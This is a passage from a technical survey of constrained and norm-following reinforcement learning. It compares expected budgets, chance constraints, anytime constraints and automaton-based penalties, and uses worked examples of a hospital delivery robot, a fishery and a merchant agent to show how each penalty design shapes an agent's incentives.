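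Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues compared the two penalties on a simulated vehicle that had to stay out of a forbidden area for a whole run with probability 0.9. Both policies met this requirement. Under the per-step penalty, a vehicle that entered the area left as fast as possible. Under the one-off penalty, it kept driving through the area, which lowered the average cost from 7,580 to 7,260.

They also simulated a fishery that had to keep its stock above a minimum for 100 steps with at least 75 percent probability. With a one-off penalty, the policy fished more heavily early on and, once the stock was at high risk, fished for whatever was left. With a per-step penalty, it protected the stock for most of the run, then deliberately crashed it near the end, when few steps were left to penalize. The average catch was about 130 units with the one-off penalty and 122 with the per-step penalty.

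### Violating on purpose

A chance constraint can also make it optimal for an agent to violate a norm it could have tried to follow. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example. Doing nothing has cost 0 and always violates the norm. Trying has cost 1 and satisfies the norm half the time. If the norm must be satisfied with probability at least 25 percent, the only optimal policy is to try with probability 1/2. Always trying would double both the success rate and the average cost.

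They found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps, without touching an obstacle, in at least 60 percent of runs. The standard policy often gave up near the start. In the simplest of four layouts, the average cost was 0.96 for its failed runs and 16.38 for its successful ones.

Their alternative minimizes only the cost of successful runs. Failed runs in the same layout then cost 6.85, because the robot failed while attempting risky routes instead of giving up at the start. In a layout with scattered obstacles, the average cost of a successful run fell from 9.21 to 7.04. The state has to include the cost so far as well as the memory of any violation.

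Ignoring the cost of failed runs could give the agent a reason to fail expensive runs. Schmid, Miller and colleagues prevent this by letting the method exclude expensive successful runs too. An excluded run adds nothing to the cost, but it doesn't count towards the required 60 percent either.

This makes sense for an aircraft, because fuel saved by crashing has no value. It does not help with a robot that is already in the fire lane, because the method leaves that run out, and nothing the robot does in it affects the objective or the constraint. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues suggest that chance constraints suit tasks that restart after a fixed time, repeat many times and have constraints that no longer matter once the agent has broken them. A hospital shift has the first two features, but the fire lane still matters after the robot has entered it. The designer can keep the chance constraint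 and add a per-step penalty to the reward to give the robot a reason to drive out.

A designer can also store more than one bit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalizes episodes that exceed a limit on that cost. Depending on the penalty, this is equivalent to limiting either the value-at-risk (a chosen percentile of the total cost) or the conditional value-at-risk.

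### Limits on each step

Wachi and colleagues also argue that a designer can transform an expected budget into a limit on the expected cost of each step. In their proof, they track the remaining budget, the original budget minus the costs so far. If the total stays within the budget, no step can cost more than what remained before it. This relies on their assumption that costs are never negative, since a later negative cost could otherwise offset an early step that exceeded the remaining budget.

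The argument has a weakness even with non-negative costs, because the expected remaining budget depends on the policy. The per-step constraint, however, uses thresholds fixed in advance. Suppose an episode has two steps, each violation has a cost of 1, and the undiscounted budget is 1. One policy violates the norm only at the first step, and another only at the second. Both stay within the budget, so the thresholds for both steps must be at least 1 to admit them. But these thresholds also admit a policy that violates the norm at both steps, for a total cost of 2. The transformation therefore works only if the thresholds may change with the policy.

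Their theorem about chance constraints calls for similar caution. They state that the per-step formulation is a conservative approximation of a chance constraint, but their proof is about the undiscounted expected count.

The substitute for a chance constraint also depends on non-negative costs. If the designer subtracts a minute for every five minutes of good driving, a robot can spend ten minutes in the lane on every shift and cancel them with 50 minutes of good driving. Its average total is then zero, even though it commits a violation on every shift. The negative costs in the construction by Mestres and colleagues don't cause this problem, because the credits add up to only δ per episode.

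Limiting the probability of a violation to δ at each step gives a much weaker guarantee than limiting it to δ for the whole episode. If the robot has an independent 1 percent chance of being in the lane at each of 240 steps, about 91 percent of shifts contain a violation. If it instead parks there for the whole of one shift in a hundred, the chance at each step is still 1 percent, but only 1 percent of shifts contain a violation. To guarantee a chance constraint of δ however violations are correlated across steps, the designer has to choose per-step limits that add up to no more than δ.

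In tasks without a fixed end, a limit on each step may be the only realistic choice. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. Discounting allows a weaker guarantee. Paternain and colleagues prove that if the expected discounted number of violating steps is at most δ·γ^T, the probability of a violation up to time T is at most δ. The theorem does not guarantee the same bound beyond T.

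## Theorems on hard budgets and anytime constraints

An agent that meets an expected budget or a chance constraint can still have a terrible episode, as long as such episodes are rare. Hard budgets and anytime constraints rule out such episodes entirely. Much of the theory comes from McMahan and Zhu, whose main results concern tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They state these results for anytime constraints, but the results also apply to a hard budget on minutes in the fire lane, because the total number of minutes never decreases.

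### Why the agent needs the running total

Suppose the delivery robot has an anytime budget of one minute in the fire lane. In the first minute of the shift, a passing trolley pushes the robot into the lane with probability 1/2, whatever the robot does. In the second minute, the robot can gain x by taking a one-minute shortcut through the lane.

A robot that remembers the first minute takes the shortcut only if the trolley missed it, for an average gain of x/2. A robot without that memory has to act the same way in both cases. If it has any chance of taking the shortcut, it will sometimes spend two minutes in the lane, so it has to stay out and gains nothing. Since x can be any size, there is no limit to how much a policy can lose by ignoring the cost so far. This is McMahan and Zhu's proof, with a trolley and a lane added.

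With an expected budget of one minute, the robot can take the shortcut on half of all shifts, because the trolley uses up half a minute on average. The robot could choose the shifts on which the trolley missed it, but tossing a coin gives the same average reward and cost. A robot that tosses a coin spends two minutes in the lane on a quarter of shifts. A smaller expected budget doesn't help, because a coin-tossing robot stays within one minute on every shift only if the budget is half a minute, and then it never takes the shortcut.

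McMahan and Zhu also argue that policies for expected budgets and chance constraints can exceed an anytime budget by any amount. Their example is weak because it contains a huge, rare cost that the agent cannot avoid, so no policy could meet the anytime constraint. But the claim is true, and the fire-lane calculations give a better example, because the robot could meet the anytime constraint by staying out of the lane. Policy B spent 20 steps in the lane in 5 percent of episodes, for an average of one step per episode. Violations of M steps with probability 1/M would have the same average, however large M is, and a chance constraint doesn't limit their length either.

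### Small changes in the budget

Suppose a shortcut takes exactly two minutes and is worth 10. The robot gains 10 under an anytime budget of 2 minutes but nothing under an anytime budget of 1.99 minutes. Under an expected budget of 1.99 minutes, it could take the shortcut on 99.5 percent of shifts and gain 9.95 on average.

McMahan and Zhu prove that the best achievable value under an anytime constraint can jump in this way when the budget or a cost changes slightly, although the value changes smoothly with the rewards. They conclude that standard techniques such as linear programming, which solves expected-budget problems, do not work for anytime constraints.

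When the budget counts whole minutes, the jumps are easy to predict. A budget of 2.9 allows the same policies as a budget of 2, so the value can change only when the budget reaches the next whole number. The jumps cause more trouble for measured quantities, such as fuel or distance over a line, because a small measurement error could rule out the best route.

### Turning the constraint into an ordinary decision problem

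McMahan and Zhu's method first adds the running total u to the state s, so that the agent decides based on the pair (s, u). The designer then lists the pairs the agent could reach, working forward from the start, where the total is zero. At each pair, the designer deletes every action that has any chance of taking the total above the budget, then adds to the list the pairs that the remaining actions could lead to.

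What is left is a decision problem without a constraint, which ordinary dynamic programming can solve:

V_t(s, u) = max_a { r_t(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′, u + c)] }.

Here c is the cost of the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers only the actions the designer has not deleted. A pair with no actions left gets a value of minus infinity, so the agent avoids every action that could lead there.

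For example, suppose the robot has three steps, a budget of 1, and a shortcut at each step, worth 3, 1 and 4 in turn. The first two shortcuts run along the edge of the lane, and the robot ends up inside it half the time. The third goes straight through the lane. The table gives the expected gain from each point onward.

| Step | Count so far | Stay out | Take the shortcut | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
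| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Shortcut |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Deleted | Stay out |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 + ½·4 + ½·0 = 3 | Stay out |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Deleted | Stay out |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 + ½·4 + ½·0 = 5 | Shortcut |

The robot takes the first shortcut, skips the second, and takes the third only if the count is still 0, for an expected gain of 5. Without the count, it could risk at most one shortcut, and the best one is worth 4. At step 2 with a count of 1, the designer has to delete the shortcut because it has a one-in-two chance of putting the robot in the lane, which would bring the count to 2.

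A deletion rule that looks only one step ahead can leave dead ends. Suppose a closed corridor forces the robot through the lane at step 3. If the count is already 1, the robot has no permitted action. The backward calculation gives that state and count a value of minus infinity, so the robot takes neither of the earlier shortcuts. Dead ends cannot occur when every state offers an action that doesn't raise the count.

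The best policy in the table makes no random choices. McMahan and Zhu prove that the agent never needs to choose randomly under an anytime constraint, whereas under an expected budget it may have to mix two policies. The agent can replace each random choice with the most valuable of the actions it might have drawn. This makes no new histories possible, so the worst running total is no higher.

The method needs little computation to count violations of a single norm. A budget of ten minutes allows only 11 different counts, so the number of states grows at most elevenfold. But the agent needs a separate count for each norm with its own budget. Ten norms with a budget of three steps each can produce 4^10 combinations of counts, more than a million.

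### Why the general problem is hard

The number of possible total costs can also grow exponentially under a single norm if costs take many different values. If the costs at successive steps are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every set of steps has a different total, so 20 steps give over a million totals. McMahan and Zhu show that costs written with k binary digits produce at most H·2^(k+1) totals over H steps, so the method is fast when costs need few digits.

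Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard when costs can have many digits. The proof turns any knapsack problem into a task with a single state and one step for each item. At each step, the agent either packs the item, gaining its value as reward and its weight as cost, or leaves it out. The budget is the capacity of the knapsack. Each deterministic policy within the budget then corresponds to a set of items that fits, and the best such policy corresponds to the best set. Random policies can't do better, because some deterministic policy within the budget is always at least as good. A fast method for every anytime-constrained task would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly.

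With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that meets them can be hard. Suppose the robot has to run six errands that take 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 minutes, and it can make each trip through either the fire lane or a quiet zone. It may be in each for at most five minutes in total. The errands take ten minutes altogether, so the robot has to put exactly five minutes of errands in each area, for example the 3-minute errand and a 2-minute one in the fire lane and the rest in the quiet zone. Splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums is the partition problem, which is also NP-hard.

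McMahan and Zhu conclude that approximation is also hard. If the agent cannot quickly find any policy within both budgets, it cannot quickly find one whose reward is within 10 percent, or any other margin, of the best.

The hardness proof depends on the agent having no action that leaves both budgets untouched. If the robot may skip errands, it can meet both budgets by staying out of both zones, and finding a permitted policy is no longer hard. Agents can usually comply with prohibitions this way. The hard case arises when norms conflict or when an obligation to act forces the agent to use up one budget or another.

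### What an approximation gives up

McMahan and Zhu's approximation allows a policy to exceed the budget slightly. It rounds each step's cost down to a multiple of a small unit ℓ, which reduces the number of possible totals. Rounding lowers each cost by less than ℓ, so over H steps the true total exceeds the budget by at most H·ℓ. The resulting policy's value is at least as high as the best value achievable within the true budget, because every policy that meets the budget under the true costs also meets it under the rounded ones. For a 240-step shift and a tolerance of one minute, ℓ would be a quarter of a second.

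A designer who can't accept an overrun can plan with a smaller budget, so that any overrun stays within the real budget. The policy then never breaks the constraint, but its value may be much lower. With the two-minute shortcut and a planning budget of 1.9, the robot could lose the entire gain of 10.

This loss was small in McMahan and Zhu's tests on random knapsack-like tasks. On tasks of up to 50 steps, the version that may exceed the budget and the version that may not had similar values, even in the worst trials. The exact method already took about a minute at 15 steps. The costs were random numbers between 0 and 1, which McMahan and Zhu had expected to suit the approximation, rather than numbers chosen to produce a large jump.

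McMahan showed later in 2024 that for a single constraint, the agent can keep strictly to the budget and give up only a little reward. His method finds the lowest cost at which the agent can reach a given reward, rather than the highest reward within the budget. The state includes the agent's "value demand", the reward it still has to earn on average. The method rounds this number instead of the cost, so rounding can reduce the reward but never breaks the budget.

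In the three-step example, the robot starts with a demand of 5. The first shortcut earns 3, so the robot still needs an average of 2. It can set a demand of 4 if it stayed out of the lane and 0 if it did not, since ½·4 + ½·0 = 2. These demands give the plan in the table, whose highest possible count is 1.

Choosing the demands for all possible next states is itself a knapsack problem, which McMahan solves approximately by going through the states one at a time. The result is within ε of the best reward if rewards are not too large, or within a fraction ε of it if no reward is negative. The method applies to anytime constraints, hard budgets, and expected budgets with deterministic policies. Its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the task, but this doesn't make the method practical. One bound includes the seventh power of the number of steps, which is about 4.6 × 10^16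 for a 240-step shift, before multiplying by the bound's other factors. McMahan leaves open whether a faster method exists.

The 2024 method can't handle chance constraints or several constraints at once, because no fast method can guarantee meeting those exactly unless P = NP. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore relaxes the limits again. Its algorithm loses no reward and exceeds the limits by at most ε. It covers hard budgets, chance constraints, expected budgets and versions of these that apply at every moment. McMahan proves that no fast algorithm can give a better guarantee in general unless P = NP.

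McMahan's result also lets a designer combine constraints of different types. The lay summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a vehicle with an anytime constraint on fuel, an expected budget for CO2 and a chance constraint on wear. The hospital robot could similarly have a hard budget for the fire lane and an expected budget for noise.

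### Credit for repairs

A hard budget and an anytime constraint can differ if later repairs reduce the total. Suppose the robot moves crates and sometimes leaves one in the fire lane. Each crate it leaves there adds 1 to the total, and each one it removes subtracts 1. The budget is 2. In each of two shifts, the robot leaves four crates in the lane and removes two.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
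|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shift, cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| First shift, running total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Second shift, cost | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second shift, running total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both shifts end with a total of 2 and meet the hard budget, but only the second meets the anytime constraint, because the first has a total of 4 after step 4. If the lane was empty at the start, the running total at each step is the number of crates in the lane. A fire engine that arrived after step 4 of the first shift would find four crates in its way, and removing them later wouldn't help. The anytime constraint is therefore right for keeping the lane open, while the hard budget would suit a rule about how tidy the robot must leave the lane at the end of the shift.

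The running total is harder to interpret when the credit doesn't undo the harm. The earlier rule subtracts one minute for every five minutes of good driving. With a budget of 10 minutes, an anytime constraint still lets the robot earn this credit before it parks. An hour of good driving brings the total to −12, and the robot can then park for 22 minutes without exceeding 10. The designer can prevent this by never letting the stored total fall below zero. For crates in a lane that starts empty, the total can't fall below zero anyway, because the robot can't remove a crate that isn't there.

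McMahan and Zhu prove that their kind of approximation is also NP-hard when credits can be far larger than the budget. Their proof uses a budget of 1 and a single credit equal to half the sum of the other costs.

The two constraints also differ when the budget changes over time, even if costs are never negative. Suppose the robot receives one minute of budget per hour over a four-hour shift. If it spends three minutes in the lane in the first hour and none afterwards, its final total is within the four minutes for the shift, but it exceeded the one minute available in the first hour. McMahan and Zhu extend their exact method to such budgets by checking the total at each step against that step's limit. A hard budget is then the special case in which the limit is too high to matter until the last step.

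The extension also allows a lower limit on the running total at each step, which can express achievement obligations. For example, if the total counts deliveries and its lower limit at noon is 1, the robot must make at least one delivery by noon in every possible episode.

### What is left as a limit on each step

An agent can also store the remaining budget instead of the running total. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to turn a hard budget into a limit on each single step. The cost of a step may not exceed what is left, and the agent then updates the remainder:

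c_t ≤ b_t, b_{t+1} = (b_t − c_t)/γ,

where b starts at the full budget and γ is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the update is plain subtraction. With a budget of 3 minutes and costs of 1, 0 and 1, the successive limits are 3, 2 and 2, and one minute is left.

With discounting, the unused budget grows as if it earned interest. At γ = 0.99, a budget of 6 grows to about 11 if the robot stays out of the lane for an hour. This is why the robot in the earlier example could then park in the lane for ten minutes.

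Without discounting, limiting each step's cost to the remaining budget is the same as keeping the running total within the budget. The conversion therefore always produces an anytime constraint, which is equivalent to the hard budget only when costs are never negative. If negative costs (credits) are possible, the first crate shift breaks the limit at step 3, where the robot adds a crate with no budget left, even though its final total is allowed.

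This conversion works because the threshold at each step depends on costs the agent has actually incurred, so the agent finds out the threshold when it reaches that step. The similar conversion for expected budgets in the survey by Wachi and colleagues didn't work with thresholds fixed in advance.

The conversion makes checking easier, since the agent no longer has to estimate the total cost of everything it might do later. But the agent can still run into dead ends. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a remaining budget of 0.1 when every available action costs 0.5. McMahan and Zhu's backward calculation would avoid such a state, but it requires knowledge of the possible costs and transitions, and Wachi and colleagues want the agent to stay safe while it is still learning the costs.

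The method estimates the cost of each action along with a margin of error, and permits an action only if the estimate plus the margin is within the remaining budget. If no action passes, the agent makes an emergency stop, which returns it to the start. The method then penalizes the action that led to the stop, more heavily when the estimates are more certain. The agent can thus learn to avoid dead ends without violating the constraint, unless the estimates are wrong, which has a small probability.

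The emergency stop has to take the agent out of danger. Switching the robot off in the fire lane would leave it blocking the way, so somebody would have to carry it out before the next minute began. Wachi and colleagues note that human help can be expensive and suggest that an agent could learn to return to the start by itself.

### What a positive budget permits

A person who sets a budget of three minutes may mean it as a tolerance for accidents, but the robot will treat it as time to use. If it expects no better use for the minutes later, it will enter the lane for any gain above zero. Near the end of the shift, it has a reason to use whatever is left, since unused minutes are worth nothing to it. It may also use up the budget early on a valuable shortcut and have none left if a trolley later pushes it into the lane. A small per-step penalty on top of the budget would stop it from using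 the lane for trivial gains.

The allowance also renews with every episode. Three minutes per shift comes to 1,095 minutes over a year of daily shifts, and a fleet of ten robots could use ten times as much. A shared budget for the fleet would cap the total, but the robots would have to coordinate. *Anytime-Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) extends anytime constraints to several agents and proves that just finding permitted policies is NP-hard, even for two agents with opposed interests.

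Ending the episode when the agent exceeds its budget is not enough to enforce the budget. In some earlier frameworks that McMahan and Zhu criticise, the agent keeps the reward it has already collected, so it has an incentive to exceed the budget whenever a single forbidden step earns more reward than the rest of the episode would.

A budget of zero avoids all of these problems, but it may be impossible to meet. If a trolley can push the robot into the lane, no policy keeps the robot out with probability 1, so McMahan and Zhu's algorithm would report that the task is infeasible and return no policy.

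A designer can check in advance how small the budget can be. With one constraint, McMahan shows that ordinary backward calculation finds the policy with the lowest cost. For an anytime constraint, the smallest budget that the agent can meet from state s at step t is

W_t(s) = min_a { c_t(s, a) + max(0, max W_{t+1}(s′)) },

where the inner maximum covers every next state s′ that has any chance of occurring, and W is zero after the last step. For a hard budget, the designer leaves out the comparison with 0. It makes no difference when costs are never negative.

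Raising the budget to this minimum can make it useless. Suppose that at each of 240 one-minute steps, a trolley has an independent 1 percent chance of pushing the robot into the lane for that minute. If the robot never enters on purpose, it spends 2.4 minutes there on average. But a trolley could, with tiny probability, push it in at every step, so the smallest budget it can always meet is 240 minutes. That budget would also let the robot park in the lane for the whole shift.

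The designer can instead leave involuntary minutes out of the count, so that a budget of zero forbids only entering or staying by choice. Someone then has to decide whether driving close to the lane when trolleys are around counts as a choice. The designer could also count every minute and accept a small chance of exceeding the budget. A robot that never enters on purpose would spend more than six minutes in the lane on about 1 percent of shifts, so it could meet a requirement to stay within six minutes on 98 percent of them. Unlike the zero budget, this requirement would also permit some deliberate use of the lane.

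## Experiments with agents given explicit norms

The theorems take the violation signal c_t as given. To train an agent on a norm such as "keep out of the fire lane until 13:00", a designer needs a mechanism that tracks the agent's behavior and computes the signal from the norm. Several researchers have built such mechanisms and tested them on small simulated tasks. What the mechanism does after a violation determines whether it penalizes a long violation more than a short one.

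### Suspending a norm for a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, start from norms that no agent can fully obey. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot has a norm that all rooms must always be clean, but a person in the house keeps making new messes, so every policy has zero probability of satisfying the norm. A method that only maximizes this probability therefore rates a diligent robot no higher than an idle one.

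They solve this by letting the agent suspend a norm in exchange for a penalty. They write each norm in linear temporal logic and convert it into an automaton, a small machine whose state records the parts of the past that matter to the norm. At each step, the agent either keeps or suspends each norm. If it keeps the norm, the automaton updates as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the agent receives a penalty w, the norm's weight. The total penalty is the sum of γ^t·w over all suspended steps, so it is discounted and counted per step.

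The robot has up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to people who are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and keep people from injury (40,000). The discount factor is 0.99. In one scenario, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates within three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits. In another, broken glass lies in a room that the person may enter at each step with probability 1/8. The penalty for leaving it there for one step is at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

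In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, after which nobody will get hurt. The warning might interrupt a phone call, which adds an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. If the robot then leaves the glass there forever, it breaks the cleaning norm at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Together these penalties come to 103.96, which is less than 200, so the robot never cleans up the glass. At γ = 0.996, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 250, and the robot would clean it up, although the weights are the same.

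Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. They also consider using the average cost per step over an infinite run, but then a temporary violation would not matter, because any finite number of steps adds nothing to that average.

Their definition can also turn a per-step penalty into a one-off penalty when a duty starts at a particular moment. Suppose a signal at 9:00 starts the delivery robot's duty to keep out of the fire lane until 13:00. If the robot suspends the norm at 9:00, the automaton never registers the signal, and the robot can park in the lane all morning and incur the penalty w only once. The robot doesn't have to plan this, because the method lets it revise its past suspensions at each step. The vacuum robot's norms apply at every step, so the problem does not arise in the tests.

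### Why rewarding compliance made the agent linger

The restraining bolt, named after the device that enforces obedience in *Star Wars* droids, is a 2019 reinforcement learning method that gives an agent an extra reward whenever its behaviour so far satisfies a logical formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) explain in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* why this method suits norms badly. An agent complies with "if you are at a tree, do not extract wood" at every step when it is not at a tree. It therefore collects rewards when the norm does not apply, and it can collect more by making the episode longer.

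In one example, a merchant is under attack in an area full of bandits. It can fight its way out, extract ore from a rock and wood from a tree, and sell both at a market. It earns 50 for extracting each resource and 100 for selling it. The norm forbids extracting wood, and the merchant earns r for each step that complies. The merchant could also stay with the bandits and keep trying in vain to escape. After 15 attempts, it has taken the maximum damage and loses 50.

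| Policy | Value from the task | Value from compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Sell only ore | 50γ² + 100γ^10 | r·(1 + γ + … + γ^9) |
| Sell ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ^4 + 200γ^10 | r·(1 + γ + … + γ^9) − r·γ^4 |
| Stay with the bandits | −50γ^15 | r·(1 + γ + … + γ^14) |

The merchant prefers selling only ore to selling both if r is above 50 + 100γ^6, which is 103.1 at γ = 0.9. It prefers selling only ore to staying with the bandits if r is below 60.0. No reward r meets both conditions, so the merchant either breaks the norm or stays with the bandits. Neufeld and colleagues also saw this in their experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles.

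A lower discount factor would help here, because the merchant would give less weight to the extra steps. At γ = 0.8, any reward between about 76 and 123 works. But as Neufeld and colleagues point out, the designer may already have tuned γ for the main task.

Suppose the designer instead subtracts r when the merchant extracts wood and gives no reward for compliance. The merchant still prefers selling only ore if r is above 103.1, but it now gains nothing by staying with the bandits, so there is no upper limit on r.

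The two schemes differ only because the merchant can change the length of the episode. If every episode had H steps, a reward of r for each compliant step would add r·H − r·N to the undiscounted return, where N is the number of steps that violate the norm. The first term is the same for every policy, so the reward would have the same effect as a penalty of r for each violating step.

### What happens after a violation

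Neufeld and colleagues propose normative restraining bolts, which attach a punishment to a formula that describes a violation. This follows Anderson's idea of defining duties through violation. An automaton for each norm tracks whether the formula has come true. Whenever the automaton enters a final state, the method subtracts that norm's punishment from the reward.

Without further changes, the punishment would never stop. The formula for a violation has the form "at some point, the agent broke the norm", which stays true after the first violation. The automaton would remain in its final state, so the agent would lose the same amount at every later step, whatever it did.

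To prevent this, the method resets the automaton. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) state the rule formally in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. Let q be the automaton's current state and q′ the state it would enter next.

- If q′ is not final, the automaton moves to q′ and there is no punishment.
- If q′ is final and the norm is a punctual or achievement obligation, the agent loses the punishment and the automaton returns to its initial state.
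- If q′ is final and the norm is a maintenance obligation, the agent loses the punishment and the automaton returns to q, the state it was in before the violating step.

When the delivery robot enters the fire lane during its duty, q is the state in which the duty is in force. The automaton returns to q, so the robot is punished again for each further minute in the lane, and the punishments stop when it leaves. After a missed deadline, the automaton returns to the state in which no delivery is pending, so the robot is punished only once unless something triggers the duty again.

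Two ten-step episodes show how much the reset affects the number of punishments. In the first, a signal at step 1 requires the robot to keep out of the lane until the episode ends, but the robot is in the lane at steps 3, 4, 5 and 8. In the second, a signal at step 1 requires the robot to deliver before step 6, but it delivers at step 9. The condition "the deadline has passed" is true from step 6 onward. The table gives the counts.

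| Norm | No reset | Return to initial state | Return to previous state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of the lane | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Deliver before step 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Under the published rule, the robot receives four punishments for the lane and one for the late delivery. Returning to the previous state would work badly for the delivery because, while the delivery is pending, the automaton enters its final state whenever the deadline has passed, even at the step when the robot delivers. The automaton would then return to the pending state, and the robot would receive punishments for the rest of the episode. Returning to the initial state avoids this but also removes any reason to deliver after the deadline.

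The count also depends on how the designer words the trigger. If the delivery duty applies whenever "a parcel is aboard", rather than only when the robot has just loaded one, the trigger is still true after the missed deadline. The automaton then detects a new violation at every step until the parcel is gone, so the robot is penalized for each late step even though the rule seems to punish a missed deadline once.

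The wording can cause the opposite problem for a maintenance obligation. Suppose the robot is already in the lane when the signal starts its duty. The automaton goes straight from its initial state to a final one. After one punishment it returns to its previous state, which is the initial one, so the duty never comes into force. The robot can then stay in the lane without further punishment. A designer can avoid this by using a trigger that stays true for the whole duty, such as "the shift is under way".

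### The merchant and the second dangerous area

In the 2024 experiments, the merchant crosses a larger map with two dangerous areas and has to pass through the first to reach the market. One norm forbids entering dangerous areas, with a punishment of 5. Another requires the merchant to hand over its goods if bandits attack it there, with a punishment of 120. A duty like this, which arises when the agent breaks another norm, is called a contrary-to-duty obligation.

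After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second, even though the route through the second offered more resources. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the reset it would not have avoided the second area, because the punishment would have continued whether or not it did. They infer this from the rule and do not report a run without resets.

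This unstoppable punishment resembles a one-off penalty in that a second violation adds nothing to either, but it is larger when more time is left in the episode. At γ = 0.9 and 5 per step, the total discounted punishment is about 32.6 for a first violation with ten steps left and 9.5 for one with two steps left. A one-off penalty of 5 is the same in both cases. The unstoppable punishment therefore gives an agent a reason to postpone its first violation, and afterwards to end the episode as soon as possible. If the quickest way to the market led through the second dangerous area, the punishment would even encourage the merchant to enter it.

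Neufeld and colleagues also show how to allow a single violation. One norm punishes the merchant by 100 for extracting wood, but an exception gives the 100 back if the merchant has no wood yet. The trained merchant extracted wood exactly once. In their deadline experiment, the merchant lost 50 if it didn't reach the market before sunset, and it learned to take a shorter but less profitable route.

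### Which count the agent minimizes

The 2025 paper keeps a separate value function for each norm, with a signal of −1 for each violation that its automaton detects. It calls a policy maximally compliant if no other policy has a higher value for any of the norms from any state. The paper's first theorem is that such a policy minimizes the expected discounted count of violations of each norm. The proof is short. If v_t is 1 when the automaton detects a violation and 0 otherwise,

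max E[−Σ γ^t·v_t] = −min E[Σ γ^t·v_t].

The theorem covers an optimal policy only if the punishments are large enough to keep the agent from prioritizing its main task over compliance. A maximally compliant policy must also exist, which the paper guarantees when every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once. If norms conflict, the designer can rank them. The method then minimizes the count for the highest-ranked norm and uses the next norm to choose among the remaining policies.

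Because the count is discounted, the most compliant policy is not always the one with the fewest violations. At γ = 0.9, a maximally compliant agent would accept three consecutive violations starting 20 steps from now to avoid one violation now. The theorem also doesn't specify what counts as one violation. It would still hold if the automaton returned to its initial state after every kind of violation, but the agent would then have little reason to leave the fire lane.

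Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, had proved a similar result for a signal that is the same whether a step breaks one norm or several. This signal fails in the dangerous area, where the merchant violates a norm just by being there. Fighting the bandits and handing over the goods bring the same punishment, so the merchant fights. Neufeld also counted the violations at each step and used the count to choose between otherwise equally compliant actions, which solved the problem and led the merchant to hand over its goods.

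*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also uses a signal of −1 for a violation and learns the signal's value separately from the reward. In one of its driving examples, stopping on the road has a value of 100 for the task and −1 for the norms, while driving at 50 km/h has a value of 60 for the task and 0 for the norms, so an agent that put compliance first would keep driving.

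### Why the lower-ranked norm needed a larger punishment

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues chose the punishments by trial and error. The 2025 paper calculates them by first finding all the policies that would be best under some combination of punishments, then using linear programming to find the smallest total punishment that makes the desired policy the best.

In the main example, the merchant has to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The calculated punishments are 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline is the more important norm.

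The paper does not break down the two numbers, but the merchant's behaviour suggests an explanation. The main task already rewards the merchant for selling goods at the market, so the reward and the deadline norm both encourage the trip. The danger norm works against the reward because the second dangerous area leads to more resources, which the norm's punishment has to outweigh.

A large danger punishment also discourages the merchant from crossing the first area. With the danger norm alone, it circles near its home until the episode ends. The deadline punishment only has to make up the part of the danger punishment that the trip's earnings don't cover. If we ignore discounting and assume one punishment for each norm, the merchant loses 57.5 by crossing the first area and 15.5 by staying near home, so it will go as long as the trip earns more than 42. It may also lose 15.5 again whenever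 it is at home after sunset, because being at home triggers a duty whose deadline has already passed.

The size of a punishment is therefore a poor guide to how important a norm is. For the pair of norms about dangerous areas and handing over goods, the calculation gives punishments of 2.9 and 67.7, compared with the 5 and 120 that Neufeld and colleagues had chosen by hand. The same danger norm needed a punishment of 57.5 in the other example. Here the merchant has to keep moving toward the market, so it can't stay at home. Entering the second area would also force it to give up its goods or lose another 67.7, which probably explains why such a small punishment is enough for the danger norm.

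Calculating the punishments for the deadline example took about two and a half hours on one processor core with up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even though the example has only two norms and a small map. The number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states, so this approach is impractical for larger tasks.

### Pac-Man with a prohibition and a deadline

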